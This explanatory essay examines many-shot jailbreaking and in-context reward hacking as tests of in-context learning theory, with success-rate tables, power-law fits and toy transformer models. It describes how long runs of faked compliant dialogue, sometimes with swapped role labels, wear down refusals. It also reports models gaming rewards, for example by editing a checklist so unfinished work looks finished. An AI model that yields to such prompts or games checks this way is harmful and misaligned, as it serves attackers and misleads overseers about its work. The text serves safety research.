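# Many-shot jailbreaking and in-context reward hacking as tests of in-context learning theory

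## What the two failures are and what counts as a prediction

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training, and the prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. Suppose a prompt consists of the lines "Tokyo: yen", "Warsaw: zloty" and "Delhi:". A capable model will very probably continue with "rupee", even though the prompt contains no instruction to name currencies. The first two lines produce this effect without changing the weights, so if they are removed, the model might as easily continue "Delhi:" with a description of the weather.

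A shot is one worked example in such a prompt, made up of a request and its response. Models usually learn in context from shots, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out that they also learn from feedback on their answers, and that several leading theories cover only learning from examples.

Researchers have attributed two safety failures to in-context learning. Both occur in models that have gone through post-training. A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant that declines harmful requests.

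In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker gets a safety-trained model to misbehave by showing it dozens to hundreds of examples, or shots, of the misbehaviour. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with a series of harmful requests, then put their real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, the attack failed with five shots on tasks where it worked consistently with 256. Anthropic, Claude's developer, suggests in its summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, that the attack is a special case of in-context learning.

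In-context reward hacking occurs when a model games a score or stated goal during use, through feedback in the prompt and without further training. Reward hacking is an older problem from reinforcement learning. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent kept collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, produced something similar with fixed weights. They had one model both write and judge an essay over several rounds of revision. The judge's scores rose, but the scores of human graders using the same rubric did not keep up. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, used tasks in which a model could earn a high reward only by cheating, for example by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw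 its reward, reflected on how to improve, and tried again. One attempt is an episode, and a series of episodes kept in the same prompt is a rollout.

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker gives the model many examples of the bad behaviour. In the reward-hacking experiments, nobody demonstrates the behaviour, and the model arrives at it from its own attempts and their scores. A theory of learning from examples must therefore be extended further to explain reward hacking.

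### Measuring the effect of more examples

Counting successful attacks can miss in-context learning, because the measured success rate can stay at zero while the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a response, and averaged it over many requests. More likely responses have a lower NLL. With natural logarithms, a response with probability 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69, and a response with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6. The NLL applies to the exact wording of one response, so it can stay high even if the model would readily give a different harmful answer.

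As the number of shots n grew, this average followed a power law:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

If C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL is 10 at 1 shot, 5 at 4 shots, and 1 at 100 shots. For a single response, those are probabilities of roughly one in 22,000, one in 150, and more than one in three. Quadrupling the number of shots halves the NLL from any starting point.

That regularity is easiest to see on log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Taking logarithms of both sides, with K = 0, gives

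log NLL = log C − α log n

which is a straight line. C sets the height of the line (the intercept) and α how steeply it falls (the slope, stated as a positive number). Strictly, C is the value at one shot, since the formula has no finite value at zero. A positive K is a floor: the line bends and levels off, and no number of examples brings the NLL below K. Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless question-answering tasks as well, and this is a large part of their case that jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. The shared curve is suggestive, though two different mechanisms can produce curves of the same family.

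### Toy tasks and the theories built on them

Researchers who want to know why such curves arise mostly start with toy tasks rather than commercial models. Toy tasks are small artificial learning problems whose data source is fully known. For example, a prompt might contain the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, followed by 10 on its own. The researcher chose the rule (double the number and add one), so the right answer is 21. If the researcher adds noise to the pairs, textbook statistics still gives the best possible guess after any number of examples, and the researcher can compare the model's answer with that guess.

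Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small models from scratch on sequences from five artificial sources, all equally common. When they fitted their theory to the models' behaviour, it gave the five sources roughly equal starting weights, which they could check against the true frequencies. Nobody can run the same check on a model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody has a list of the "sources" of internet text or knows how common each one is.

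This work has produced three kinds of theory. The first attributes the effect to attention, the operation by which a transformer (the design behind most current language models) draws on earlier text. Attention in effect averages over the examples, and the average grows steadier as they accumulate. The second, the in-context regression view, holds that training has given the model a learning procedure something like gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce an error), which fits a rule to the examples in the prompt as a statistician fits a line to points. The third, the Bayesian view, treats the examples as evidence about a hidden task. The model starts with a prior, a weight on each task it might be facing, and each example shifts those weights towards the posterior, the weights after the evidence.

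Sceptics reply that a flexible formula will fit a smooth curve whatever process produced it, and that success on artificial data may not carry over to language. *Foundational Challenges* partly supports them. It notes that some of the theories assume data much simpler than natural language, and that researchers disagree about which algorithm the transformer runs even for linear regression, the best-studied toy task.

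### Three grades of prediction

Whether a theory predicted a failure depends partly on timing. An advance prediction is a claim derived from a theory and published before the result it concerns. A held-out forecast predicts data that the researcher did not use to fit the theory's free parameters, such as C, α and K. An after-the-fact fit is agreement obtained by choosing the formula or its free parameters after seeing the data.

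Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on their toy models. When they fitted each formula to all the points on each curve, the four performed almost equally well, with average errors between 0.0268 and 0.0279 on their scale, and the Bayesian formula was marginally the worst. When they fitted each formula to only the first 5% of the points and forecast the rest, the Bayesian formula did best. Forecasting is plainly the harder test, but they already knew the earlier power-law results when they devised the Bayesian formula, so its success cannot count as an advance prediction of the curve.

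The content of a prediction matters as much as its timing. A direction is the easiest thing to predict correctly, here that more examples make the shown behaviour more likely. Every theory of in-context learning implies this, and so does common sense, so a correct direction cannot favour one theory over another. The shape of a curve is harder to predict. A power law without a floor, for example, rules out an S-shaped curve, provided the measurements cover a wide enough range to tell the two apart. A number is the hardest to predict. A theory might hold that a model's NLL shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, as the error of an ordinary average does. That would fix α at 0.5 before any measurement, and a measured slope of 0.2 would refute the theory. A theory that leaves α open would be compatible with either value. A held-out forecast of a number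 can therefore test a theory more strongly than an advance prediction of a direction.

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a result already known. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) records William Whewell's view that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and John Stuart Mill's reply that such successes are calculated to impress the ignorant. Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) is more useful here. It suggests that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a data set as well as its pattern.

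In their example, two scientists have the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on the first part and forecasts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If nothing more is known about the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. But if both theories are available, one can compare them directly using the statistician Akaike's score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the theory gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their argument, knowing who saw which data, and when, then provides no further evidence. By that standard, the power law is penalized for three adjustable parameters on every curve it fits, and any rival should be penalized at the same rate.

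Data can support a good explanation devised after the fact, sometimes strongly. In Colin Howson's example, an urn holds an unknown share of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share among those drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it came from them, because everyone accepts the background model of independent draws from a fixed urn with one unknown number. John Worrall makes the corresponding point about light. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the fringes in a two-slit experiment, but the fringes support the resulting version of the wave theory only if there is some other reason to believe that light is a wave.

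When researchers fit the formula to results from a toy task, they know how the data were generated because they built the source. They know much less about the source of the data when they fit it to results from a large commercial model. Fitting the formula to the measured curve gives values for C, α and K, but support for the theory behind the formula has to come from other evidence.

A recent attempt to explain many-shot jailbreaking is a mixed case. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote that the mechanism "remains unexplained" two years after Anil and colleagues described the attack. They measured a drift in two models' internal activity as the number of shots rose from 1 to 16, and proposed that harmful examples in a prompt act like a small dose of fine-tuning on those examples. This explanation came after the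 fact, and it doesn't account for the drift's growth. Their formula for the drift divides the summed effect by the number of examples, so more examples of the same kind would make the drift steadier but not larger. The explanation also led them to a defence, a single refused request placed after the attacker's, which sharply reduced the success of attacks. That test could have failed, so the result is some evidence for their explanation, although a fresh refusal at the end of a prompt might well restore caution on the Bayesian view too.

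In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) counts data as predicted whenever nobody designed the hypothesis to fit them, even if the data came first. Astronomers knew of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, yet it usually counts as a prediction of the theory because it seemingly played no part in the theory's construction. Several theories of in-context learning date from 2022, two years before the paper on many-shot jailbreaking. If the jailbreak curve follows from one of them without adjustment, that theory deserves more credit than one fitted to the curve, even if nobody noticed the connection until later. It deserves less credit than it would for an advance prediction, because a theory has many consequences and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one that came true. Arora and colleagues report finding no earlier work that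 modelled the curve of in-context learning from a claim about the underlying algorithm.

The grade a theory earns bears on whether toy tasks are evidence about large models. Suppose a developer has measured a model at 1, 4 and 16 shots and wants to predict the effect of 10,000 shots. The curve with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0 gives NLLs of 10, 5 and 2.5 at the measured points. A curve with C = 9, α = 0.585 and K = 1 gives 10, 5 and about 2.8. Ordinary scatter in the measurements could hide the difference, so goodness of fit will not distinguish the curves. At 10,000 shots, however, the first curve puts the probability of the harmful response at about 90%, and the second at about 35%. A theory could help the developer decide between them if it gave a reason for or against a floor (K), and if it had already earned some trust by correctly predicting a shape or a number for large models before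 the data came in. Without such a record, the toy results are a source of hypotheses, and the developer still has to run the long prompts.

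## How jailbreak success grows with the number of examples

By 2023 researchers already knew that a handful of bad examples could sometimes jailbreak a model. Using hundreds of examples became practical only during that year, as the context window (the longest prompt a model accepts) grew from about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, to the length of several novels. Anil and colleagues then measured how the jailbreak success rate grows with the number of examples. Their models are now old, and the success rates are a poor guide to current products, but any theory of many-shot jailbreaking has to explain that growth.

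### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. For the malicious requests, a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote about 10,000 questions that break AI companies' usage policies and compliant answers to them. Each prompt contained between 1 and 205 of these question-answer pairs in random order. For the personality items, the researchers took yes/no questions from an existing dataset that probes for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and every example gave the malign answer. The insult task used 568 ordinary questions on subjects like cooking or buying a guitar, and the assistant in the examples answered them with abuse.

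Using about a dozen labelled cases as a guide, Claude 2.0 classified each reply to a malicious request as a refusal or as potentially harmful. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. It also judged whether the replies to ordinary questions were rude.

These are the shares of malicious requests that drew a harmful reply from Claude 2.0:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
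|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/256, so each cell was probably measured on 256 test questions. Up to 8 shots, the highest rate is 3 replies in 256, which is below the classifier's error rate of about 2%, so the true rate could be zero. By 32 shots, the increase in every category is too large for such errors to explain. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau even with the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. Between 128 and 205 shots, the rate still rose by ten percentage points or more in three categories. Discrimination rose by only three points, about what chance variation in 256 questions would produce,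 so that category may have reached a plateau.

A behaviour's transition point, the number of shots at which the model becomes as likely as not to show it, varied widely between tasks. It was about 8 shots for insults, between 64 and 128 for deception and discrimination, and between 128 and 205 for illegal goods. For violent or hateful requests, Claude 2.0 had still not reached it at 205 shots. The summary that the attack fails with 5 shots and works consistently with 256 is therefore rather rough. At 256 shots it fits the results for the personality items and the insults (the success rate for insults was above 90%). But the model produced insults about half the time at 8 shots, so it presumably produced some at 5, and between 27% and 61% of the malicious requests still failed at 205.

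Only the personality items allow a comparison between developers. Anil and colleagues put the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and about 128 shots were enough for all five to give the malign answer nearly every time. This covers a decent range of models, but agreeing with a callous statement is a much milder failure than explaining how to build a weapon, and developers may well have trained against it less.

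A separate group within the team used its own code to repeat the malicious-request test on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, 31% of the requests succeeded on Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in the benchmark. Combining the examples with wording from other attacks raised the figure to around 40%. GPT-4 scored the replies this time, so the effect doesn't depend on Claude judging its own output.

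### Why a smooth curve can look like a jump

For the likelihood measurements, the model did not have to write anything. Anil and colleagues took a request q\* for which they already had a harmful answer a\*, put n example pairs in front of it, and computed

NLL(n) = average of −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

where the bar means "given" and the average runs over many random draws of examples, requests and answers.

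On a yes/no item, the success rate follows directly from the NLL, because the answer is a single word with probability e^(−NLL). On the earlier example curve (C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0), the probabilities at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 shots are 0.005%, 0.7%, 8%, 29% and 54%. Someone who asked 100 such questions at each length would probably see no successes at 1 shot, perhaps one at 4, and then a steep rise, even though the model learns along the same smooth curve throughout.

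The compliance rate can't be read directly from the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a long answer. Anil and colleagues summed the NLL over every token of an answer, and for malicious requests the totals were roughly 400 to 560 across 1 to 64 shots. A total of 400 means that exact text has a probability of e^(−400), which is effectively zero, yet at 64 shots Claude 2.0 complied with between 14% and 37% of requests. Most of the total must come from the many possible ways of wording an answer, and only a small part from the choice between refusing and complying.

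The slope for these answers is shallow, under about 0.1 on average over that range, and similar in all four categories. On the yes/no items, however, the NLL fell by several powers of ten within 128 shots. A theory that predicts one slope for all in-context learning is hard to reconcile with these results unless it also accounts for what the answers consist of. It might do so through the floor, K. If wording adds a fixed amount to the NLL that no number of examples can remove, the rest could be falling much faster than the straight-line slope suggests.

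The smoothness of the curves also calls for caution. To save computing, Anil and colleagues ran the model once over each long prompt and recorded the NLL of every answer in it, so one pass gave a measurement at each number of shots. Neighbouring points on a curve therefore come from largely the same questions, which removes scatter that independent samples would have shown. The paper gives no error bars. The downward trend is too large and too widespread to be an artefact, but the fit to an exact formula may look better than it is.

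### The same shape on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks from six datasets: LogiQA (logic problems), TriviaQA (trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and Winogrande, CommonsenseQA and CREAK (all common sense). They call the shared power-law pattern "some evidence" that jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning have related mechanisms, which seems about right.

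The slopes differed from task to task, and the measurements don't identify a component inside the model that produces both the harmless learning and the jailbreak. Anil and colleagues also used different models for the two sets of curves. They ran the harmless tasks on the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, and the attacks on the finished assistant. This helps their case in one way, because the same shape appears both before and after post-training, but running both kinds of task on one model would have been a cleaner comparison. An intervention would be better still. If disabling the parts of a model that learn trivia or logic from examples also disabled the jailbreak, a common mechanism would be hard to deny. Anil and colleagues offered a simplified mathematical model of attention that produces power laws, but they left testing it for later work.

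If many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, a defence that suppresses in-context learning would also take away the model's ability to learn harmless tasks from examples, which is one of the main reasons for giving it a long context window.

### Model size and formatting

At these lengths, small differences in slope greatly change the number of shots needed. With C = 10 and K = 0, a yes/no answer reaches its transition point at about 210 shots if α is 0.5, and at about 85 if α is 0.6. Lowering C from 10 to 9 while keeping α at 0.5 reduces the transition point only to about 170 shots.

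Anil and colleagues compared models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to have steeper slopes and so needed fewer examples, which raised the worry that the attack would become more effective as developers scaled up. But for an older family of models, with up to 52 billion weights, they fitted results on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a formula in which a model's size sets the floor and does not affect the slope. The same formula did not fit results on the psychopathy items. So a larger model sometimes learns faster from examples and sometimes just starts from a better position, and a theory should explain when each happens.

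On the insult task, Anil and colleagues changed the formatting by swapping the labels on the user's and assistant's turns, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. A modest difference in slope would have been hard to see, though, because the plotted NLLs ran only from about 120 to 140. If anything, the unusual formats made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had covered only the standard labels.

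They also looked at Claude's internal activity when the labels were unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. From 1,000 ordinary conversations, they calculated the typical difference between the model's activity on the two standard labels. Over the first few examples in a new prompt, the activity on "banana" moved toward the user side of that difference and the activity on "orange" toward the assistant side, even when the assistant spoke first. The model was evidently working out from context who was speaking. That would explain why odd labels hinder an attacker so little, at least on a model that can do this.

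### Later tests

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same kind of curve on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with up to 48 examples. Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper, so the replication isn't fully independent, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test. Two other language models judged the replies. With no examples, they rated 1% to 8% of replies inappropriate. With the maximum number of examples (28 or 48, depending on the dataset), the figure was 21% to 46% on three sets of harmful requests and 96% to 97% on insults. The rate for insults again rose early, reaching 42% with four examples, when it was no more than 7% for the harmful requests.

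Ackerman and Panickssery's formatting results only partly match the earlier ones. On insults, replacing the standard role labels with invented ones left the slope unchanged, as Anil and colleagues had found on the same task. On the three sets of harmful requests, the invented labels flattened the slope and cut the share of inappropriate replies at maximum length to 1% or less. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small has trouble interpreting unfamiliar labels, and they may be right. Results from two models on insults support the claim that formatting affects the intercept and not the slope, but results from one model on harmful requests are evidence against it, so it shouldn't yet count as a general fact that theories must reproduce.

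Dai and Patel (2026) report the most recent measurements on open models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They gave four models 1,404 harmful requests, each preceded by up to 128 examples, and ran each request twice with different random examples. A separate classifier labeled the refusals, and they counted every other reply as compliance. With no examples, Google's Gemma-4-31B complied with 22.4% of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with 10.3%.

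After 64 examples, 48 of them harmful and the rest innocuous, Gemma-4-31B complied with 68% to 73% of requests in the two most effective orderings. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3.1-32B also complied more as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B stayed close to its starting rate throughout. In the longer prompts, the mix of examples had a small but statistically detectable effect on it, which disappeared when the innocuous examples were close rewrites of the harmful ones. The vulnerability therefore persists in some models released after 2023, though at least one newer open model largely resists it. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B against this kind of attack.

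The GPT-OSS-20B experiment measured refusals, not likelihoods, which limits how useful its results are for theory. The attack's success rate against Claude 2.0 on malicious requests was also nearly flat up to 8 shots, while the negative log-likelihood (NLL) was already falling. The same might be true of GPT-OSS-20B at 128 shots, in which case longer prompts could eventually succeed, or its NLL might be flat too. The model's weights are public, so someone could measure the NLL, which would help decide between these possibilities.

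No public many-shot figure has come to light for the leading commercial models of 2026, although a developer may have reported one in a system card, the safety document released with a new model. Other attacks still sometimes succeed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives success rates for a single persuasively worded request, without feedback or repeated attempts: 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Those prompts don't rely on a long run of examples, so the rates don't show how success grows with the number of examples or what 256 examples would do to the same models.

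## Toy transformers: averaging over examples and in-context regression

Anil and colleagues explain their curves with a roughly two-page mathematical sketch of a model far simpler than Claude 2.0. It predicts that as the number of shots, n, grows, the success rate approaches a limit, with the remaining gap proportional to 1/n.

### One attention head that takes an average

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. A head assigns a weight to every earlier token, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) computed from those tokens. Later layers use this output.

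In Anil and colleagues' toy model, the early layers summarise each shot at its last token. In the prompt "banana → yellow, grass → green, sky →", the summaries would be stored at "yellow" and "green". A single attention head at the end of the prompt then gives all the summaries equal weight, so its output is their average. The later layers use this average and the final question to produce an answer, so the shots affect the answer only through the average.

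The sketch simplifies two findings about real models. The first is the task vector. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues both found in 2023 that prompts with about ten examples lead a model to form a single vector that represents the task. When researchers copy this vector into a run without examples, the model often does the task anyway. The second is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. After "Ms Okafor opened the door and Ms", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Ms", which makes "Okafor" likely. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has copied each token's identity onto the next token. In a string such as "a a a a", every earlier position matches equally well, so the induction head takes a plain average, as the toy model requires.

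Let vᵢ be what the averaging head would output if all its weight went to shot i. With n shots it outputs

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If the shots are independent draws from one source, the vᵢ scatter around some mean v, and hₙ settles towards v as n grows. Its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Now let f(h) be the probability of a harmful answer to the final question when the head outputs h. Treating h as a single number for simplicity, the standard approximation near v is

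f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)(hₙ − v) + ½ f″(v)(hₙ − v)²

where f′ is the slope of f and f″ its curvature. Averaging over many random prompts removes the middle term, because hₙ is above v as much as below it. The squared distance averages s²/n, where s² is the variance of one shot's summary. This leaves

average success ≈ f(v) + s² f″(v) / (2n)

The first term is the limit and the second is the gap. For a head that outputs many numbers, s² and f″ become matrices, and the gap still shrinks as 1/n. The published derivation omits the ½, which doesn't affect the exponent. If the limit is neither 0 nor 1, the NLL also approaches its own limit with a gap proportional to 1/n, so α = 1 in the formula NLL = C n^(−α) + K.

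Anil and colleagues also derive the same exponent in a second way. Every prompt begins with a start-of-sequence token, a marker that carries no content, and a head always gives it some weight. If the marker gets w times the weight of one shot, its share of the total is w/(n + w). When w is 20, the share is 95% with one shot, 50% with 20 shots and 9% with 205. As the share falls, the head's output moves from what it reads at the marker towards v, and for large n the remaining distance is proportional to 1/n.

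### How the averaging model fares against the data

In the averaging route, the curvature f″ determines whether success rises or falls as the attacker adds shots. Suppose f is the usual S-shaped curve, which bends upward below 50% and downward above it. If the limit is 80%, the gap is negative and success climbs towards the limit. If the limit is 20%, success starts above the limit and falls towards it. Averaging therefore doesn't by itself imply that more examples help the attacker.

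An S-shaped f also predicts too much success with a single shot. If the summaries scatter evenly around v and the limit is above 50%, average success is already above 50% after one shot. But Claude 2.0 went from almost never complying with deception requests to usually complying as the number of shots grew, so this version of the model is wrong.

The averaging account can fit better with a different f. Suppose the model complies only when the head's output is close to v in ten independent directions at once, and a single shot's summary typically misses by about three times the tolerance in each. With bell-shaped scatter and tolerance, average success would be about 0.0006% at 1 shot, 3% at 10, 62% at 100 and 95% at 1,000, which is much closer to the measured growth. Averaging a hundred shots reduces the noise enough that the output often lands in the small region where the model complies.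 However, nobody has shown that compliance occupies such a small region inside a real model.

The marker route explains the direction of the effect more easily. With no shots the model refuses, so any shift of weight from the marker to the shots should raise compliance, provided v itself favours compliance. If w is again 20, and the log-odds of compliance run from −8 with all the weight on the marker to +2 with all of it on the shots, the success rates at 16, 32, 64, 128 and 205 shots are 3%, 14%, 41%, 66% and 75%. Claude 2.0's rates for deception were 6%, 18%, 37%, 51% and 73%. The match is weak evidence, because anyone who picks three numbers after seeing the results can get about this close.

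The exponent should be a better test, but the 1/n formula holds only near the limit. In the ten-direction example, it correctly gives a success rate of 95% at 1,000 shots, but it gives an impossible minus 400% at 10 shots. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau for malicious requests even at 205 shots, so most of their measurements are probably outside the range where the formula applies.

Their curves also differ greatly in steepness. The average slope is about 0.08 for the long harmful answers and between 1.4 and 1.9 for the psychopathy items. These values are approximate because they were read off published plots, but no plausible reading error would bring both to 1.

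A floor K could account for the shallow curve. If K is about 397 and the rest of the NLL falls exactly as 1/n, the total still goes from 560 at 1 shot to 400 at 64, roughly as measured. The floor and a pure power law differ at intermediate shot counts. With the floor, half of the fall comes from the second shot and the NLL is down to about 418 by the eighth, whereas a straight line on log-log axes would put it near 473. Anil and colleagues present these curves as power laws with similar exponents, which would be an odd description of curves that had nearly finished falling by the eighth shot. Still, settling the question requires fitting both formulas to the original data and comparing their errors.

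A positive floor can't explain the steep curve, because it can only flatten a line. The marker route can temporarily produce slopes above 1, while success is still far from its limit and the log-odds are changing quickly. This lets the model account for the steep curve, but the model is then compatible with almost any average slope over the range researchers have measured, so those slopes do little to test it.

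There is one more point in the marker route's favour. On an older family of models, Anil and colleagues found that a "bounded" power law described the psychopathy results well even at small n:

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

Unlike the ordinary formula, it has a finite value at zero shots. They acknowledge that it might fit better just because it has an extra adjustable number, n_c. But the marker's share, w/(n + w), equals 1/(1 + n/w), so the marker route gives a reason for the extra number and predicts α = 1. A fitted α far from 1 at large n would be evidence against the marker route.

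### Indirect evidence about the mechanism

There seems to be no published test of this mechanism on many-shot prompts, but several studies address parts of it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which is close to the averaging step. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small transformers trained from scratch on regression also formed task vectors, but they remained noisy.

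*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) uses interventions inside Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, to trace how information from individual examples reaches the answer on five tasks. The two steps in the title resemble the toy model's first two stages. But if "contextualizing" means that each example's representation depends on earlier examples, the summaries aren't independent draws, and their average may not converge at the rate the derivation assumes.

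*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) is less encouraging for the marker route, in which the share of attention determines the outcome. It covers jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in misleading text. Attention shifted towards the wrappers, but by the same amount whether or not the model then complied. Removing selected attention heads reduced compliance, while only turning them down had weak and inconsistent effects. This is tentative evidence against the marker route, because the experiments used wrappers rather than shots and coarse attention statistics could miss one important head.

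An experiment that repeats one shot a hundred times could distinguish the two routes. In the averaging route, repetition has no effect because the average of a hundred identical summaries is the same as one summary. In the marker route, the marker's share still falls, so success should rise.

### What a small transformer learns from regression

The averaging model begins with an assumption about what an attention head does. Research on in-context regression instead trains a small transformer on a toy task and then works out what it has learned. Each prompt contains n pairs of inputs and outputs generated by

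y = w · x + noise

where x is a list of d numbers and w is a hidden list of d coefficients, different in every prompt. (This w has nothing to do with the marker's weight.) The model has to predict y for one last x.

Theorists make the problem solvable by using linear self-attention, which still multiplies every token with every other but skips the step that turns the results into weights adding up to 1. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) shows that the useful part of such a model's prediction is an average of y times x over the examples, multiplied by a correction learned in training.

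For example, let d = 1 with no noise, and let the hidden coefficient be 2. Inputs of 1, −1 and 2 then give outputs of 2, −2 and 4. The products of input and output are 2, 2 and 8, which average 4. If the squared inputs averaged 2 during training, the model has learned to divide by 2, so it estimates the coefficient correctly as 2. If the three inputs were all 1, the products would average 2 and the model would wrongly estimate the coefficient as 1, because it would still divide by the training average of 2 instead of the prompt's average of 1. As the number of examples grows, this error disappears if the inputs come from the training source, because the two averages converge, but it persists if they come from a different source.

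One step of gradient descent on the mean squared error, starting from a coefficient of 0, gives a multiple of this average product, and a step size of ½ gives the average itself. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) extended the correspondence to several layers, with each layer acting as one step, and reported strong evidence that attention-only transformers trained on simple regression tasks learn this solution.

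### What the regression theories predict about more examples

Of the regression theories, the one closest to the jailbreak curves comes from Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. They wanted to know how wide and deep a transformer should be for a given amount of computing. In their simplest case, where inputs vary equally in every direction and there is no noise, their formula for the loss of a one-layer model works out to

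error = 1 / (1 + n/d)

as a fraction of the error with no examples. (The paper prints the square of this expression, but its general formula gives the version here.) With d = 100, the error is a half at 100 examples and a quarter at 300. This is once more the bounded power law with α = 1, here with n_c equal to the number of coefficients to learn. A model with unlimited depth does much better, and its error falls in a straight line to zero at 100 examples.

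Real data vary much more in some directions than in others. When the variation follows a power law and each prompt has its own set of main directions, Bordelon and colleagues find

error ≈ (training-time term) + (width term) + (depth term) + c n^(−νβ)

Here ν measures how quickly the variation falls from the strongest directions to the weakest, and β measures how little the answer depends on the weak ones. The data therefore determine the slope. Ten times as many examples reduce the last term by about a fifth if νβ is 0.1, and by a factor of about thirty if it is 1.5.

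These theories can therefore fit both the shallow curve for long harmful answers and the steep one for psychopathy items. They don't predict either, because nobody knows how to measure ν and β for a dialogue about illegal goods. They also concern squared error on numbers, and extending them to the NLL of a sentence is a large step.

The formula is more specific about model size. Once a model is trained, the other three terms are fixed and together act as a floor. A larger model should have a lower floor and the same slope. This matches Anil and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but not their results on the psychopathy items. This is not a strong record, but Bordelon and colleagues did not build the theory to match these results, so the agreement deserves some of the credit that Dellsén would give a prediction.

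Lu and colleagues add a reason to expect a floor even with endless examples. In their long-prompt limit, the error depends on the noise ρ, on κ (the number of distinct training tasks divided by d) and on τ (the number of training prompts divided by d²). When κ and τ are both above 1,

error → ρ + ρκ / ((κ − 1)(τ − 1))

With ρ = 0.01, the floor is 0.03 (three times the noise) when both ratios are 2, and about 0.011 when both are 10, so more thorough training lowers the floor towards the noise. In some settings with limited training, the error is lowest at a moderate number of examples and then rises. But the most extreme cases, where the error grows without bound, occur because the mathematics leaves out the usual penalty on large weights.

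Lu and colleagues also checked their theory on transformers with ordinary attention. They did not expect the exact algorithm to carry over, so they tested broader predictions, such as the amount of training data at which the error peaks and the shift from memorising training tasks to learning new ones. These predictions held up reasonably well. The results support the theory of how training shapes in-context learning, which is a separate question from how a finished chatbot's error changes with the number of shots.

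### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

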